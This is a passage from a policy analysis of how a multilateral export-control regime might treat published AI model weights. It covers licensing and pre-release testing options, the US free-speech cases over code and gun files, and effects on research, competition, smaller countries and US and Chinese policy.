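If the entry keeps the exemption, the company's main difficulty is with the private copies. A standing EU authorization lets exporters send most listed items to a few friendly countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States. The company could use it to send the London copy unless the EU excluded weights. The Singapore copy would need a license from the French government unless the company made the cloud company wait for the public release.

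The standing authorization would also cover the server in Virginia, but not the people in Moscow or Dubai who download from it. A server in France would not solve this, because EU law treats making technology available online to people outside the EU as an export. The company would need to know whether France follows the American view of first publication or the Dutch one. The regime could remove the doubt by stating in the entry that it does not control weights the exporter makes public through the export itself. Once the weights were public, the testers in London could do what they liked with their copy.

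Removing the exemption above the threshold would leave the company much worse off. A license application normally names a recipient and a use, and a public download has neither. A French official would have to approve an export to everyone at once, including the Russian army, although EU sanctions already ban dual-use exports to Russia. Unless governments created a special license for publication, they would almost always refuse the application.

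The company could instead check who each applicant was before giving out the file. Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to make such checks and would destroy the core of open access. The checks would not remove the license requirement either, because Imperial College does not consider a file to be in the public domain if people have to register for it. A release only within the EU would avoid most licensing, but one user could put the file on a foreign website the same day. The company would probably publish a smaller model below the threshold and keep the large one closed.

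The regime would also have to decide how to treat models that developers published before the entry took effect. A cut-off date could exempt them permanently. Without one, a German university could keep its copy, because having a file is not exporting it, but would need a license to send it to a partner in Brazil, even though the partner could download the same file from somebody else. The same problem arose with gun files in 2013, when the State Department made the Texas company Defense Distributed take down its files for a plastic pistol. People had reportedly already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days.

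The EAR cover nearly everything in the United States, wherever it came from, so the entry would apply to a Chinese model above the threshold if the American host stored it on a server in Virginia. The host would have to block foreign downloads of the model, while ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site in China, could continue to give the same file to the same people.

A requirement to notify or test is easier to reconcile with open release. If the company only had to send the French government the file's web address on release day, as with unusual encryption code, complying would take almost no effort. The notice would also achieve little, because the press reports the release of a frontier model anyway.

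A test before publication could do more. The company might give a government laboratory the weights for 30 days, the longest period in the American voluntary framework for closed models. The laboratory would remove the safeguards, because someone will surely do so after release, and measure how well the model could attack computer networks or help design a pathogen. The company could publish the weights if the results were below an agreed level. Otherwise it could retrain the model without the most dangerous material and try again, or keep it closed. *Beyond the Binary* favors a similar approach, in which the degree of openness depends on a risk assessment.

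The other members would have to accept the French test result, or the company might face dozens of tests. Even a 30-day wait would hurt, since it would have lengthened Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release by almost half. Developers publish thousands of modified versions of popular open models, and no laboratory could test them all. The regime could exempt versions with little further training, but it might then miss a version whose further training, though small, was aimed at something dangerous.

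Testing models before release would block only those that fail, whereas removing the exemption for published weights would block every model above a set threshold. Testing is therefore the better design for a government that thinks some models are too dangerous to publish, provided the test is good enough to identify them. However, it cannot help with copies already downloaded if someone discovers a new danger after release.

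### Free speech and files

In the United States, a license requirement for publishing would also raise First Amendment problems. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which are rules that require official permission before someone speaks. They have dealt with export controls on files in three well-known disputes.

As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. An article in Lawfare recounts that the State Department refused to let him share its source code or even the paper describing it. A district court held in the 1990s that both were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999, two of three appeals judges agreed about the source code. They reasoned that cryptographers used it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and they objected that officials had almost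 unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the 1999 opinion is not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a license, but not the electronic version. In 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. But the judges also thought the government could regulate what code does if the regulation served a substantial interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. They sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

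Defense Distributed sued over its pistol files in 2015. The following year an appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to let it put them back online while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that a delay would harm the company only temporarily, while files posted in the meantime would remain available forever, even if the government won. A developer that asked a court to let it publish weights before trial would face the same argument. The government settled with the company in 2018. An appeals court later let BIS take over regulation of the gun files because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision, not on speech grounds.

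Bernstein and Junger won largely because people read source code. The same Lawfare article argues that weights are different because nobody reads them. But a recording of a song is also an unreadable file, and the First Amendment protects music. A more useful test may be whether the file communicates anything from its publisher to its recipients. Under that test, a university that publishes weights so that others can check a paper's findings has a fair claim to protection. A company that releases a coding assistant has a weaker claim because it is mostly distributing a tool, though researchers may learn a lot from taking it apart.

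Legal scholars disagree about whether model weights are protected speech. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, so courts should apply the strictest review to restrictions on them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not a message from one human to another, but accepts that some regulation of weights could be unconstitutional. Even if weights are speech, the Junger ruling would let the government regulate their function, so a developer might still lose its case.

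Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965, requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Ordinary export licensing has no comparable protections, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the usual process for challenging an agency's decisions. An American license for publishing weights would therefore need its own procedure.

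A duty to notify would probably hold up in court, and a test with a short deadline has a reasonable chance of surviving. Removing the exemption and letting officials decide looks most like what the judges rejected in Bernstein's case. Other members of a regime have their own protections for expression, but European human rights law lets governments impose proportionate restrictions on it for national security. An American court could therefore free developers in California from a rule that still applied in Paris and Tokyo.

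### The effects on research, competition and smaller countries

Researchers need weights for work that they can't do through an API, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer or changing it to see what happens. A high threshold would not affect most of this work, because university laboratories can rarely afford to run the largest models. It would do more harm to research on abilities that appear only in those models, and safety researchers outside the big companies have good reason to study those abilities.

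The evidence on competition is mostly argument, much of it from interested parties such as Nvidia, which favors open weights and sells chips for running them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Nvidia and Microsoft both published, nevertheless concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because a developer cannot control the weights after release.

*Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, as calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The center disagrees and wants governments to abandon export controls that miss their aims. Ball's argument is plausible, since a company that spends billions on a model earns less if a free one nearly matches it a few months later. So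 far, though, the leading closed developers have kept increasing their spending even with open models close behind.

Smaller countries have more at stake. Just Security argues that most governments and universities will never have the resources to build a frontier model from scratch, so they will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects that used models from the French company Mistral as at least part of their base, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. If Mistral could no longer publish its best models, these projects would have to use older ones or find another supplier. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Bulgaria and Poland could veto an entry that restricted Mistral in this way, and they might well do so.

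If a multilateral control restricted open release, users of open models would probably look to China. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* describes a market of closed American models and open Chinese ones, and warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted the Chinese models uncritically. Just Security argues that shutting down open development in the United States would turn the world toward Chinese models without slowing China down.

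In early December 2026, the best American open model was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. If Washington had banned every American open model that week, a foreign user willing to run Kimi K3.1 Pro would have lost nothing in general ability. This is a strong objection to a ban as a safety measure. A ban would mostly hurt users who cannot or will not use a Chinese model, such as a European defense ministry.

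Whether developers would move abroad is less certain. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad controls may lead to "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which companies choose the country with the weakest rules. A multilateral control would leave fewer such countries. A frontier developer would also have to move its staff and find tens of thousands of chips in a country outside the regime, and American rules might still apply to those chips. Smaller teams could move more easily, but few can train a model above the threshold.

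The safety case for restricting open release depends on the danger. If a Chinese model that can find software flaws is already public, withholding a French model of similar strength mainly deprives French defenders of a useful tool. The case is stronger for a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because every country, including China, would have reason to keep it off the internet.

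### Current policy in Washington and Beijing

Neither government stops developers from publishing weights. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models exempts American open-weight models, though Xinhua cited people familiar with the plan as saying that open models might face a review later if they made a breakthrough in capability. A White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security does not mention open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

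American officials have been more interested in restricting Chinese open models than American ones. Tech Policy Press reports that some in the administration suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, which also mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed the industry letter in response.

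An export control is an odd tool for this purpose because it restricts what leaves a country, and the Chinese models start abroad. It could stop an American host from passing them on to foreigners, but not a Chinese host from offering them to Americans. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints, such as the chips needed to train the next model.

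In October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed automatic licenses for open releases. It had earlier held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (July 2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that the talks covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that concern about American models such as Mythos had given Beijing more reason to protect its own.

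Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would turn Beijing against open release, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A serious cyberattack on China or a demonstration that a model could help make a biological weapon seems more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they might require developers to filter the training data instead of forbidding publication. Chinese experts told him that because their models are about six months behind American ones, they expect Americans to encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block a release.

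Chinese companies may also close their models for their own reasons. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks it probably did so to win customers for its cloud business. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its largest models and, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that run them.
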